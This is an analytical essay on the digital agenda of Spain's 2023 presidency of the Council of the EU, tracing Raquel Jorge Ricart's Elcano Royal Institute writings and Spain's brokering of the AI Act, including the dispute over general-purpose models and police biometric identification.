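# Raquel Jorge Ricart on the digital agenda of Spain's 2023 presidency of the Council of the EU

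## The presidency, the pending laws and the analyst

Spain held the presidency of the Council of the European Union from July to December 2023. The Council brings together ministers from the 27 member states and, with the European Parliament, negotiates and adopts EU law. It was considering several large digital laws during those months, including the AI Act, which sets duties for artificial intelligence systems according to their risk. Raquel Jorge Ricart, then a technology policy analyst at the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid, wrote about the presidency's digital agenda before, during and after Spain's term.

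### What the chair can and cannot do

Each member state holds the presidency for six months, and its turn comes every thirteen and a half years. Spain's 2023 presidency was its fifth. According to the Council of the EU, the presiding country sets the work programme and agendas, chairs the ministers' meetings (except those on foreign affairs) and most of the preparatory meetings, and negotiates for the Council with the other EU institutions. Three successive presidencies form a "trio", and Spain's partners were Belgium and Hungary. The trio agrees on an 18-month agenda, and each country then writes its own six-month programme.

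Much of the presidency's work is drafting. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and officials from the member states examine it in a working party. The presidency collects their objections and writes compromise texts. Once the states agree on one, the Council has a common position, called a general approach or a negotiating mandate. Parliament settles its position separately. Council, Parliament and Commission then negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues, where the presidency speaks for the Council. A deal reached there is a provisional agreement, which becomes law only after lawyers and linguists have gone over the text and both Council and Parliament have formally adopted it.

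All this gives the chair a good deal of influence over which files move and when, but much less over what a law finally contains. The Council describes the presidency as "by definition, neutral", an honest broker that may favour neither its own preferences nor those of another member state. Scholars have long asked how far that holds in practice. Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, points out that the office formally amounts to chairing meetings, but that governments have added procedural powers over the agenda and the brokering of deals, which a holder could use for its own ends. The Dublin think tank IIEA, in *What is the Presidency of the Council of the EU*, says that a presidency does not determine the EU's political agenda on its own but can influence the pace. Because the chair is meant to be neutral, it is fairer to judge Spain by how many files it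 moved and how well it brokered them than by whether the laws came out as Madrid would have liked.

Pace mattered more than usual in 2023 because European Parliament elections were due in June 2024, the last month of Belgium's presidency. The Elcano Royal Institute, in *Ten principles for Spain’s Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2023), called Spain's presidency the last full one before that vote. If negotiators did not agree on a law by December, Belgium would have a few months to reach a deal. After that, the law would wait for a new Parliament, and Hungary would hold the presidency.

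Spain called an early general election for 23 July 2023, three weeks into its presidency, though the country had not expected to vote until December. The Elcano Royal Institute wrote that the early vote "undoubtedly weakens" Spain's attempt to establish itself as a leading member state and would constrain the first two months of the presidency. It also saw an advantage, because with the vote over, party calculation would have less influence on how people judged the results in December. That was optimistic about how quickly Spain would form a government. Barcos noted in the Spanish press that José Manuel Albares was still only acting foreign minister when he reported to the cabinet that the presidency was meeting all its objectives.

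### The five laws on 1 July 2023

Two of the five digital laws that matter most here already had a political deal when Spain took over. One was in trilogue, and the member states had yet to agree a common position on the other two.

The Data Act regulates who may access and use data from connected products, such as factory machines and home voice assistants. It also covers switching between cloud providers. The maker of a connected product often holds the data it generates, and the law opens that data to others. The Council and Parliament had to bridge their differences on trade secrets, among other points, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament and Council Release Agreed Text on Data Act*.

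Spain did not broker that deal, which was reached while Sweden held the presidency. The Council's press release, which IEU Monitoring (2023) reproduces, is dated 27 June 2023 and quotes the Swedish minister, Erik Slottner, on "today's agreement". Some accounts give 28 June, the date on the European Commission's *Data Act* (2023) press release. The dates differ because the negotiators finished shortly before midnight, as Table.Media's *Data Act* (2023) reported. Only formal adoption was left for the second half of the year.

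The revised regulation on European digital identity, known as eIDAS 2, requires member states to offer citizens a digital wallet, a mobile app that lets people identify themselves to public and private services across the EU. The Commission proposed the revision in June 2021, and the Council agreed its general approach in December 2022. On 29 June 2023, two days before the handover, Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional EU Council/European Parliament political agreement on key elements*.

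That agreement was less complete than the one on the Data Act. It covered only the "key elements", which the negotiators still had to turn into a final legal text. In a later press release, also published by IEU Monitoring (2023), the Council described the agreement as "initial" and subject to further technical adjustments. Spain therefore inherited real work on digital identity, but the main political bargain had already been struck.

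The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and backs both with fines. By the summer of 2023 the hardest new subject was general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks and underlie generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. According to DigitalES's *Nota informativa dossieres legislativos* (2023), a briefing by a Spanish digital industry association, Parliament wanted companies to register such models in an EU database before launching them. Parliament also wanted systems built on the models to disclose that their output came from AI, help people tell deepfakes from real images, and include safeguards against illegal content.

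Trilogues on the AI Act had begun on 14 June, under Sweden's presidency, and the next two fell on 18 July and 26 September, under Spain's. A presidency can offer Parliament little in a trilogue unless it knows how far the member governments will move. *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*, from Agence Europe, reported that national officials in the telecommunications working party were to review the Council's position on 5 July so that Spain could consult the governments before negotiating with Parliament.

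The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications)* (2023), a background note for a ministers' meeting on 2 June, gives home cameras, refrigerators, televisions and toys as examples, and explains that products should be secure throughout the supply chain and their lifetime. The Commission proposed the law in September 2022. The Czech and Swedish presidencies both worked on it, and Sweden put forward several compromise texts, but ministers only took stock of progress at the June meeting. Talks with Parliament could not start until the Council had a position.

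The Cyber Solidarity Act would have member states use shared resources to detect and respond to large cyber incidents, while the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that attackers might exploit. The Council had not agreed a general approach on the Cyber Solidarity Act either when Spain took over the presidency.

### What Spain said it would do

Spain presented its digital plans to the other governments on 26 May 2023 in a three-page note, *Work programme of the incoming Presidency* (2023). The note put AI first and cyber resilience second. Spain also wanted first results from its AI sandbox, a supervised trial of AI systems, and planned to finish the talks on the Interoperable Europe Act, a law to make public digital services work across borders. Beyond legislation, the note covered support for start-ups, a rethink of telecommunications rules and a digital alliance with Latin America and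 the Caribbean.

Four days later Spain replaced the note with a revised *Work programme of the incoming Presidency* (2023). The two are almost identical, but the revision strengthened Spain's commitment on the AI Act and weakened its commitment on the Cyber Resilience Act. On the AI Act, Spain had first said it would make its best effort "in the negotiations" with Parliament, and now said it would make its best effort "to conclude the negotiations". On the Cyber Resilience Act, Spain had called it "our task" to reach a general approach, so that talks with Parliament could begin. Now it would only take the Council's negotiations "as far as possible". Spain did not explain either change in the note, but they matter to anyone quoting it to judge whether the presidency kept its commitments.

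The official programme for the semester is vaguer than both. In it, the Spanish Presidency of the Council of the EU (2023) set four priorities: reindustrialising the EU and securing its open strategic autonomy, the green transition, social and economic justice, and European unity. Open strategic autonomy means reducing the EU's critical dependencies on other countries while staying open to trade and partners. Digital policy was part of the first priority, under which Spain wanted the EU "at the forefront of the technological revolution" with rules that reward innovation and protect users' rights.

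In the telecommunications pages of its programme, Spain undertook to "promote" the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, to "continue the work" on the Cyber Solidarity Act, and to carry on with the digital identity regulation. It gave no deadline for any of them. It also mentioned developments from Gaia-X, a European initiative on shared data infrastructure. The Data Act does not appear in those pages or in either version of the May note, presumably because Spain expected Sweden to conclude the negotiations on it.

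Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, was more definite than the programme. According to DigitalES, she said Spain would put special emphasis on the AI Act and aim for an agreement.

### Jorge Ricart and her texts

Jorge Ricart's background is in security and international relations rather than law or computer science. She holds a master's degree in security policy from George Washington University, with a concentration in technology and cybersecurity, and another in international relations from the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. Before that she studied sociology, political science and public administration in Valencia and Paris. During the presidency she was Elcano's policy analyst for technology and for EU and international affairs, according to her slides for the Gaia-X summit of November 2023 (*Spain’s Geopolitical Positioning and Data Strategy*). The Institute's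 profile, *Raquel Jorge Ricart*, now lists her as a non-resident fellow.

Jorge Ricart often argues that Spain lacks a technology foreign policy, a single position on technology that its ministries share in foreign affairs. She had first-hand knowledge of that gap and a professional stake in filling it, having earlier helped plan a National Strategy on Technology and Global Order under a technical assistance contract with Spain's foreign ministry. The Elcano Royal Institute describes the strategy as Spain's first approach to technology diplomacy. Jorge Ricart has also been a consultant for the European Commission, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Raquel Jorge*.

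Her views are not always easy to separate from those of her colleagues. The fullest text from before the presidency is a chapter by Enrique Feás, Jorge Ricart, José Pablo Martínez, Miguel Otero Iglesias and Federico Steinberg (2022), and all five signed the whole of it, including the pages on technology. It appeared in *España en el mundo 2023*, coordinated by Molina and Tamames (2023), who also coordinated the following year's edition (*España en el mundo en 2024*).

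Only the Institute signed the *Ten principles*. The Spanish original, *Un decálogo de cara a la Presidencia española* (2023), came out just before the presidency began, and the English version came out the day after the general election. After the presidency, Jorge Ricart (2024) wrote under her own name in the magazine Agenda Pública about EU technology policy after the European elections.

The remaining texts' dates and authors come from Elcano's dossier *Spanish Presidency of the Council of the EU 2023* (2023) and its theme page *Digital Agenda for Europe*.

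| Date | Text | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2021 | *Towards a new technology foreign policy line in Spain and the EU* | Jorge Ricart alone |
| 20 December 2022 | Economic and technological chapter of *España en el mundo 2023* | Jointly: Feás and colleagues |
| 30 June 2023; English version 24 July | *Ten principles for Spain's Presidency* | The Institute |
| 4 July 2023 | *Geopolitical aspects of the EU's Data Strategy* | Jorge Ricart alone |
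| 10 August 2023 | *Development aid and geopolitics: the EU's Global Gateway initiative* | Jointly: Jorge Ricart and six others |
| 8 November 2023 | *Policies and tools for strengthening the European semiconductor ecosystem* | Jointly: Judith Arnal, Emilio García García and Jorge Ricart |
| November 2023 | Slides for the Gaia-X summit | Jorge Ricart alone |
| 27 November 2023 | *The geopolitics of Generative AI* | Jointly: Jorge Ricart and Pau Álvarez-Aragonés |
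| January 2024 | *España en el mundo en 2024* | Coordinators: Molina and Tamames |
| 6 June 2024 | Article in Agenda Pública | Jorge Ricart alone |
| 30 January 2025 | *Priorities for the international agenda of EU's digital policy in the 2024-2029 mandate* | Jorge Ricart alone |

Two other Elcano publications could be mistaken for Jorge Ricart's work. Raquel García Llorente, another analyst at the Institute who is listed alongside her as a contributor to the 2023 volume, coordinated a review of Spain's European policy with Ignacio Molina in October 2023. Oscar Guinea and Philipp Lamprecht wrote the Institute's April 2023 article on the D9+, an informal group of the EU's more digitally advanced states. Jorge Ricart and her co-authors had discussed the same group four months earlier.

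## What was expected of Spain before the presidency

Before the presidency, Jorge Ricart published two texts about Spain's digital role in Europe, in December 2022 and March 2023. The Elcano Royal Institute published a third just before the presidency began. The three texts' forecasts about the pending laws are fairly brief. They focus more on Spain's standing in Europe and on Jorge Ricart's argument, which she had been making since 2021, that Spain needed a foreign policy for technology as well as laws and industrial projects.

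### The forecast of December 2022

The economic and technological chapter of the volume that Molina and Tamames coordinated came out separately on 20 December 2022, before the book. Feás, Jorge Ricart and their three co-authors expected the presidency to be the core of Spain's technology work in 2023. The foreign minister had previewed ten objectives for the semester, two of which they considered digital.

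Jorge Ricart expected Spain's role in each pending law to depend on how far the law had got by then. Spain would oversee the completion of the digital identity regulation and move the Data Act forward. It might also have to take on the AI Act if that fell behind during Sweden's presidency, and Jorge Ricart warned that member states could have different, sometimes opposed, views on it.

The forecast held up well for the AI Act, which was still in trilogue when Spain took over. It was too cautious about the Data Act, on which Sweden reached a deal in June. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE made the same mistake much later. Its *8 priorities for the Spanish EU Presidency* (2023), published in April, still listed the Data Act beside the AI Act as a file at "crunch time". Feás and his co-authors also left out the Cyber Resilience Act, although the Commission had already proposed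 it.

They had a mixed view of Spain's own standing. The EU's Digital Economy and Society Index compares member states on skills, connectivity, business use of technology and digital public services. Spain rose from 11th place in 2020 to 9th in 2021 and 7th in 2022, with good results on connectivity and public services, but its small and medium-sized firms were slower to adopt digital technology and its skills were weak. In the European Innovation Scoreboard for 2022, Spain came only 16th of 27, as a "moderate innovator" that was improving slowly and falling further behind the EU average. The two rankings are compatible because a country can improve its connectivity and online public services without its companies innovating much. Feás and colleagues thought Spain's recovery plan needed more reform relative to investment.

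### A proposing role for the D9+

The rise in the digital index mattered to the five authors partly because it would give Spain more weight in the D9+. They saw the group as a place for dialogue that did not put forward proposals and had no institutional structure through which its members could act together on the EU's strategic autonomy in technology. They suggested that Spain could encourage that role during its presidency and give the group momentum that would last afterwards.

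Guinea and Lamprecht were more specific in the article that Elcano published four months later, *Why the D9+ Group should provide stronger leadership in European digital policy*. They asked for proper meeting agendas, a long-term work programme and a permanent secretariat. They saw the D9+ as a club of small and mid-sized open economies that should speak up against the interests of the larger ones and ensure that reforms to help business offset burdensome new rules. But Feás and his co-authors wanted the group to serve strategic autonomy. It can try to do both, but governments that want to depend less on American cloud companies will not always agree on proposals with those that want closer integration with them.

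The D9+ has since moved some way towards what both articles called for. In Dublin, the ministers of the D9+ (2024) promised to work with each other and the Commission to apply the EU's new digital laws coherently. In Luxembourg, the D9+ (2026) adopted a declaration on simpler rules, the single market and an open form of digital sovereignty. Luxembourg put the results on the agenda for the next day's meeting of EU telecommunications ministers, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the D9+ Ministerial meeting* (2026). The group's structure changed less. The Currency's *Ireland just led the D9+ group for six months*, written after the Dublin meeting, described an informal gathering with a rotating chair and "no particular structure". Because Ireland and Luxembourg hosted these meetings, the meetings are weak evidence that Spain's presidency prompted the changes.

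### A bridge between France, Germany and the D9+

In March 2023 Jorge Ricart and Miguel Otero, one of her co-authors from December, wrote about the D9+ again in a chapter on digital and industrial policy. The chapter is in *La influencia de España en Europa*, a book on Spanish influence that Simón, García and Molina (2023) coordinated with the presidency in mind. Jorge Ricart and Otero based the chapter on meetings in 2018, 2019 and 2022 with Spanish officials and companies active in Brussels, and in places they report those people's opinions rather than their own.

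Jorge Ricart and Otero began from Europe's weakness in digital business, where only two of the 25 largest technology, telecommunications and internet companies were European. France and Germany favoured an active industrial policy, perhaps with looser merger rules so that large European "champions" could form. The Nordic countries suspected protectionism. Some Spaniards in the debate wanted to join France and Germany, while others wanted Spain to follow its own interests in Latin America, the United States and eventually Africa. Jorge Ricart and Otero described a third course, in which Spain would work with France and Germany but keep its own agenda. It could then mediate between the Franco-German axis and the D9+. They repeated that the D9+ would first need a formal structure and an agenda that went beyond sharing information.

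Spain had some qualifications as a mediator. It is the EU's fourth-largest member state and belongs to the D9+, unlike France and Germany. But the chapter's own conclusions leaned somewhat towards one side, and a Nordic minister might reasonably have questioned the neutrality of a mediator who shared them. Jorge Ricart and Otero accepted that most champions would probably be French or German, and that Spanish firms might suffer. For example, the proposed merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom could have hurt Talgo and CAF in Spain. They still thought that resisting such mergers would be a mistake in the long run, because Spain would lose too if Europe could not compete.

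Jorge Ricart and Otero reported some consensus, especially among Spanish businesses, that Europe had too much regulation. Companies accepted that citizens and consumers should be at the centre of the discussion, but said that excessive rules made it harder to compete with Chinese and American firms. They wanted law that protected people and still left room for a competitive technology sector. The chapter does not estimate what the rules cost or single out the AI Act or the Data Act as examples. Jorge Ricart and Otero listed both among the measures closest to an industrial policy, because the AI Act would let companies experiment before going to market and the Data Act would strengthen shared European data spaces. The complaint is best read as a record of what Spanish companies were telling Elcano before the presidency.

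The paper divided AI into three parts: computing power, which developers need to train models; the collection and storage of data, which requires platforms and cloud services; and the design of algorithms. Spain competed at a high level in algorithms but was weaker in the other two, and the academics who wrote the algorithms needed better access to the data held on platforms and cloud services.

Jorge Ricart and Otero welcomed one government project, a supervised trial of AI systems known as the regulatory sandbox. Nadia Calviño, then Spain's economy minister, wrote in the same book that Spain was developing the EU's first AI sandbox with the Commission to work out good practice for applying the future regulation. Jorge Ricart and Otero called the plan very good news because they wanted Spain to be more active in Brussels. They also wanted more Spaniards in the posts that manage digital policy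 and more Spanish firms in European industrial consortia.

### The Institute's ten principles

The Elcano Royal Institute published its ten principles in Spanish on 30 June 2023. The fifth principle covers technology alongside fiscal rules and economic security, and gives technology only a few paragraphs. The Institute wanted a technology-based industrial policy that would not damage the internal market. It worried that governments would respond to American subsidies by racing to subsidise their own companies, a race the richer member states would presumably win.

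The Elcano Royal Institute listed the AI Act, digital identity and the "cyber-resilience of strategic sectors" among the laws that Spain would have to move forward or finish. The last phrase is probably a loose reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates products rather than sectors. The Data Act had been on the Institute's list in December but was no longer there, as a political deal on it had been reached three days earlier. The Institute did not discuss what any of these laws should contain. It asked Spain to handle the EU's regulatory power well in the Council, because technology was central to open strategic autonomy.

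Real Instituto Elcano's *Un decálogo de cara a la Presidencia española del Consejo* (2023) describes Europe as further behind in technology than in fields such as the energy transition, whereas the English translation describes Spain this way. The Spanish wording fits the passage better because the passage is about the EU's autonomy, and the Institute does not seem to have intended the criticism of Spain found in the English version.

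*Spanish Presidency 2023*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, recommended the Institute's principles as a basis for a fuller review of the semester's agenda.

The technology section ends with a deliberate criticism of Spain. The Institute called the presidency "a warning to Spain itself" because Spain had no cohesive external technology policy that presented a single position and went beyond legislative and industrial measures. More and more European countries were developing one. The English text links at this point to Jorge Ricart's 2021 paper.

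### Why laws and industrial policy were not enough

Jorge Ricart wrote that paper before she joined Elcano's staff. When the Institute published the Spanish version, *Hacia una nueva línea de acción exterior tecnológica en España y Europa*, in February 2021, she was a Fulbright fellow in Washington and a trainee at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Spain's foreign ministry was planning a strategy on technology and global order, and she set out what the strategy would need. The English version, *Towards a new technology foreign policy line in Spain and the EU*, published in March, offers the Spanish case as a model for other mid-sized EU states.

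Jorge Ricart wrote that most governments treat technology as a theme within other kinds of diplomacy, such as trade or security. She thought it had become "a diplomacy in itself", because it blurs the line between foreign and domestic policy. For example, an embassy may depend on a private company to learn that a government has shut down the internet on election day, and a Spanish multinational may need political as well as commercial information before it invests abroad. If each ministry answers such requests separately, the country reacts case by case without an overall policy.

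Jorge Ricart wrote that technology foreign policy is "far more domestic than it seems at first sight", since a country cannot credibly promote abroad what it has not built for itself. Spain therefore had to meet its own digital targets first, including extending 5G from 30% to 100% and getting a quarter of companies to use AI and big data. The foreign policy she had in mind thus depends on industrial policy.

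She thought domestic strength and good rules would still not be enough, because other powers were competing for influence by other means. While the EU drafted laws on large platforms and cybersecurity, Huawei had won a $172.5 million contract for a "smart city" project in Nairobi. She repeated the point that July in *What is at stake for Spain*, a post on the EU's new trade and technology council with the United States. "The referee does not score goals", she wrote, in reply to EU foreign ministers who had just stressed the Union's role as a regulatory power.

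Jorge Ricart therefore concluded that somebody in government had to be in charge. Her design had three parts: vision, mandate and coordination. The vision had to outlast changes of government and be based on consultation with companies, regions and civil society. She noted that the National Security Department already assessed digital threats, but Spain also needed a body to pursue its aims abroad, so she proposed giving that mandate to a directorate in the foreign ministry. For coordination, the directorate would work with the departments for digitalisation, industry, science and defence, and embassies and trade offices would need staff who understood the subject.

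Jorge Ricart also wanted Spain to have a technology ambassador. Spain had appointed an ambassador for hybrid threats and cybersecurity in 2020, but she thought the remit was too narrow and the format too weak. She argued for a permanent representative with executive powers. Denmark had created the first post of this kind in 2017, with offices in Copenhagen, Silicon Valley and Beijing.

Jorge Ricart identified the problem more convincingly than she showed that her proposed solution would work. She described the Danish ambassador's objectives and way of working, but gave no case in which the post had changed the outcome of a negotiation. The December 2022 chapter even contains a partial counterexample. In it, Feás, Jorge Ricart and their colleagues wrote that Spain's Charter of Digital Rights was reflected in the first European declaration on digital rights, which they counted as real influence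 in a slow and contested field. Spain had achieved this without a technology foreign policy. Neither text is binding, but the declaration was important enough for Spain to build on it in the digital work programme it sent to the Council of the EU in May 2023.

By December 2022, the five authors were already making the argument that Elcano would later repeat. They said that Spain's position depended on legislation and industrial policy, and that it still lacked a "third layer", technology foreign policy. They also pointed to assets that Spain had not connected through a common strategy. Barcelona was to be a landing point for the world's longest submarine cable and would host a technology centre run by two UN agencies. Spain took part only timidly in DIANA, NATO's programme for defence start-ups and research, and kept to maritime security.

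They wanted to bring all this under a single policy that ministries would share equitably. This was less centralised than Jorge Ricart's own earlier proposal, in which a foreign ministry directorate would centralise the work. The other ministries might have accepted a shared policy more readily, though such a policy can easily end up with no one to enforce it.

### One voice from a neutral chair

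The five authors argued that a common policy was urgent because it would let Spain exert influence with a single voice during the presidency. An obvious objection is that the chair is meant to be neutral, and a government that used it to push a Spanish line on technology would be misusing it.

The Institute answered this briefly in its tenth principle. Spain had begun preparing in 2021, aiming to run the Council professionally and add momentum to European integration. It also wanted to raise its profile and promote some of its traditional priorities, but only as far as the neutrality "inherent to the position" allowed. The Institute did not say how far that was. Elsewhere in the text, it wanted Spain to be an "honest broker" on climate laws, but also called the presidency a great opportunity for Spain to promote its initiatives, including those on technology.

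If the single voice means that Spain's ministries agree among themselves before they chair a meeting, it does not threaten Spain's neutrality, and the other governments would probably welcome it. But promoting a Spanish position on how strict the AI Act should be could compromise that neutrality, because Spain was brokering the law.

Relations with countries outside the EU leave more room for a national agenda, but the rotating presidency has less power there. Pedro Serrano, a Spanish diplomat and EU ambassador, explained in the book by Simón and colleagues that since the Lisbon Treaty the EU's High Representative has chaired the foreign ministers' meetings, where ministers discussed the geopolitics of technology in July 2021. The country holding the presidency still hosts informal meetings, and sometimes summits, at which it can draw attention to its own interests. The Institute proposed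 a Trade and Technology Council between the EU and Latin America and the Caribbean, similar to those with the United States and India. This proposal suits the presidency's role well, because Spain could argue for it without favouring any side in a law it was negotiating.

The D9+ proposal is harder to reconcile with Spain's role as chair of the Council. *The D9+ Getting the Digital Message Through*, the think tank CEPA's account of a 2026 roundtable, describes the group as favouring openness over protectionism. If Spain had organised a dozen governments to make joint proposals on digital policy while it brokered digital laws among all 27 member states, the other 15 would have had grounds to complain. Feás, Jorge Ricart and their co-authors did not address this problem. Spain could have avoided it by keeping the group to subjects that were not under negotiation, or by leaving the proposals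 until 2024.

In practice, governments expect to gain from the presidency, as García Llorente points out in *Balance de la quinta presidencia española del Consejo de la Unión Europea* (2024). The examples given are Germany, which chaired the Council in 2020 when the EU agreed its pandemic recovery fund, and France, which chaired it when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both countries gained credit by leading a common response to an emergency. These cases support the Institute's order of priorities, which puts competent chairing first, more than they support using the semester to advance a national technology agenda.

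Spain would have needed its technology foreign policy in place before July for the single voice to be useful. In December 2022 the five authors still treated that as possible. By 30 June the Institute was writing about the policy as something Spain lacked.

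## The laws and the analyses from July to December 2023

Spain chaired four of the five political trilogues on the AI Act. On 18 July the negotiators agreed on most of the chapter on innovation. The third trilogue, planned for 26 September, took place on 2 and 3 October, and Spain failed to get a deal on which systems count as high-risk. On 24 October the negotiators agreed on how to classify them. Two big disputes remained for the last meeting, on 6 December: what developers of general-purpose models should have to do, and whether police could use AI to identify people in public places.

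Spain's own papers show how it handled both. Before the trilogues, it wrote to the national ambassadors in Brussels, set out possible compromises and asked how far their governments would go. The three most relevant notes, dated 17 October, 24 November and 28 November, are all titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

### General-purpose models

The Council's December 2022 position covered general-purpose AI systems that companies might build into high-risk products, and left the Commission to adjust the detailed requirements later. Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties that applied to the underlying models, which negotiators mostly called foundation models, even before anyone built a product on them. For example, if a company built a recruitment tool on someone else's language model, Parliament's rules would apply directly to the model's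 developer.

In the note of 17 October, Spain proposed a tiered approach. Every developer would document its model, evaluate it by standard methods and give information to the companies building on it. Developers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce wider risks, and let approved outsiders attack the model to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Spain suggested similar duties for systems used at scale, provisionally those with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. A new AI Office in the Commission would enforce the rules and could suspend a model as a last resort.

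After the October trilogue, this looked like the basis of a deal. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, and Spain presented a draft text on 5 November. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reported that the talks broke down five days later because larger member states wanted to withdraw the tiered approach.

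France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative on 18 November. Under it, developers would publish technical information about their models under a code of conduct and face penalties only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", a phrase quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself.

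That argument works best for a narrow tool whose use is known in advance. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, because a company that builds on one cannot easily check how the developer trained it or what else it can do. Spain had made much the same point in October, writing that such companies needed information from the developer to build safe products that complied with the AI Act. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, conceded on 15 November that leaving the matter to a future AI body and secondary legislation might unblock the talks, but added that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

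Spain then moved towards the three governments' position. At a technical meeting on 27 November it told Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. In its note of 28 November Spain went somewhat further and proposed legal obligations, though "only very limited" ones. Every developer would have to evaluate and document its model, publish a summary of its training content and make the model's output detectable as artificial. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

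Developers could prove that they complied by following an approved code of practice or in some other way. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code to replace legal duties, but Spain offered one as a way to meet them. Spain did remove outside red-teaming, which it had proposed in October, from the list of developers' duties.

Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reported that the ambassadors approved the new mandate on 1 December. According to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*, France still opposed tough rules, while other countries were somewhat more flexible. Spain was confident that it could bring all three governments back under the Council's mandate.

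The last trilogue opened on the afternoon of 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators suspended it. They resumed on the morning of Friday 8 December and reached a provisional agreement shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe. They had settled the rules on general-purpose models in the first session. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity and report on energy efficiency. Other developers have lighter transparency duties. The negotiators kept the codes as a way to help developers comply.

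The strict rules apply to models whose training uses computing above a threshold, measured in floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Spain had proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in November. The negotiators agreed on 10^25, a tenth of that, which brings more models under the strict rules.

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed on this subject, and it had when compared with the three governments' paper. But Parliament had already abandoned its uniform rules, and the agreed tiers look more like Spain's October proposal than like either side's opening position. The November dispute seems to have changed the structure of the rules fairly little. Spain acted roughly as a neutral chair should, loosening its text when the large states objected and accepting stricter duties when Parliament held firm, so it is hard to find a specifically Spanish line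 on AI in these drafts.

### Biometric identification by police

Real-time remote biometric identification means comparing people's faces or other physical features with a database as cameras film them. Parliament wanted to ban it in publicly accessible spaces without exception. The Council wanted a ban with broader exceptions for police than the Commission had first proposed.

Spain's October compromise kept exceptions but narrowed them. Police could search for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, rather than victims of any crime, and for suspects in 16 types of serious crime instead of 32. A threat to life or a terrorist threat would have to be specific, substantial and imminent. Possible safeguards included a judge's approval and regular reports to an EU body.

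Parliament had asked for several other bans. In the note of 24 November, Spain warned that member states had "very limited flexibilities" and proposed to accept only some of the bans. The law would ban the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It would also contain narrow bans on sorting people by certain beliefs or characteristics and on predicting whether an individual will offend. Most of the other uses Parliament wanted to ban would be classed as high-risk, meaning legal but regulated.

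In return, Spain asked the governments for a concession they had not planned to make. Parliament wanted organisations to assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before using it. As broker, Spain told the ambassadors in the note that some form of this was "absolutely necessary" for a deal. To keep the concession as small as it could, it proposed a light version limited to public bodies and private providers of services of general interest.

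Agence Europe thought the Council had the advantage in this part of the final talks. Police may use real-time identification in certain cases with prior authorisation, and in an emergency they may deploy a high-risk tool that has not yet passed its conformity assessment. According to the Council of the EU's press release on the deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the exceptions cover "genuine, present, or foreseeable threats". "Foreseeable" is a looser test than "imminent", the word used in Spain's October proposal.

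The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also a press release, lists a "limitation" on biometric identification by police, while the Council, describing the same compromise, listed the "possibility" of using it. At the end of the year, the agreement was still provisional and officials had not finished the text. The ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

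### Generative AI as a geopolitical question

Elcano published *The geopolitics of Generative AI* (Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés, 2023) on 27 November, the day of that difficult technical meeting and eleven days before the deal. Jorge Ricart wrote it with Pau Álvarez-Aragonés of London Politica, a political risk consultancy. The paper is mainly about competition between the United States and China. They had first published the text on 14 November, four days before the French, German and Italian paper, in a volume by the think-tank network PromethEUs. They do not discuss the dispute over self-regulation. They mention biometrics as a market and a source of fake identities, but do not discuss when police should be allowed to use it.

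They found no single leader in generative AI. China had the most patent applications, while American start-ups had attracted 89% of venture capital and European ones about 5%. No European company appeared in their ranking of twelve large firms using the technology, but this is weak evidence because the ranking uses total market value, and Microsoft and Alphabet are valuable for many other reasons. The patent figures cover AI in general, not just generative AI. The investment figures are better evidence of European weakness.

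Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés expected generative AI to increase both competition and cooperation. A third of organisations in a McKinsey survey mainly wanted to use it to cut costs in their core business, which might lead them to use fewer outside suppliers. But different industries were already working together to build the infrastructure, through 116 deals worth $4 billion. Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés also reported the conclusion of a NATO discussion that the technology was not yet good enough at reasoning and planning for critical military functions. They warned of deepfakes, leaks of confidential data and a market dominated by the few firms with enough data, talent and capital.

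They also noted that American restrictions on chip exports could slow China's development of language models. Jorge Ricart's other paper that month, with Judith Arnal and Emilio García García, was about policies to strengthen Europe's semiconductor industry.

Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés thought the EU was behind economically but had "caught up" on security and rights. They wanted it to reduce risky dependencies without cutting itself off from trade, write rules that other countries might copy, and, as their main recommendation, make generative AI part of its foreign policy. The EU and the United States had already identified 65 shared AI terms through their Trade and Technology Council, but the EU's partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Singapore included little about generative AI. The two authors thought that raising it with trusted partners early would give the EU more influence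 over international principles. This applies Jorge Ricart's 2021 argument, that good rules at home are not enough without diplomacy, to a new technology.

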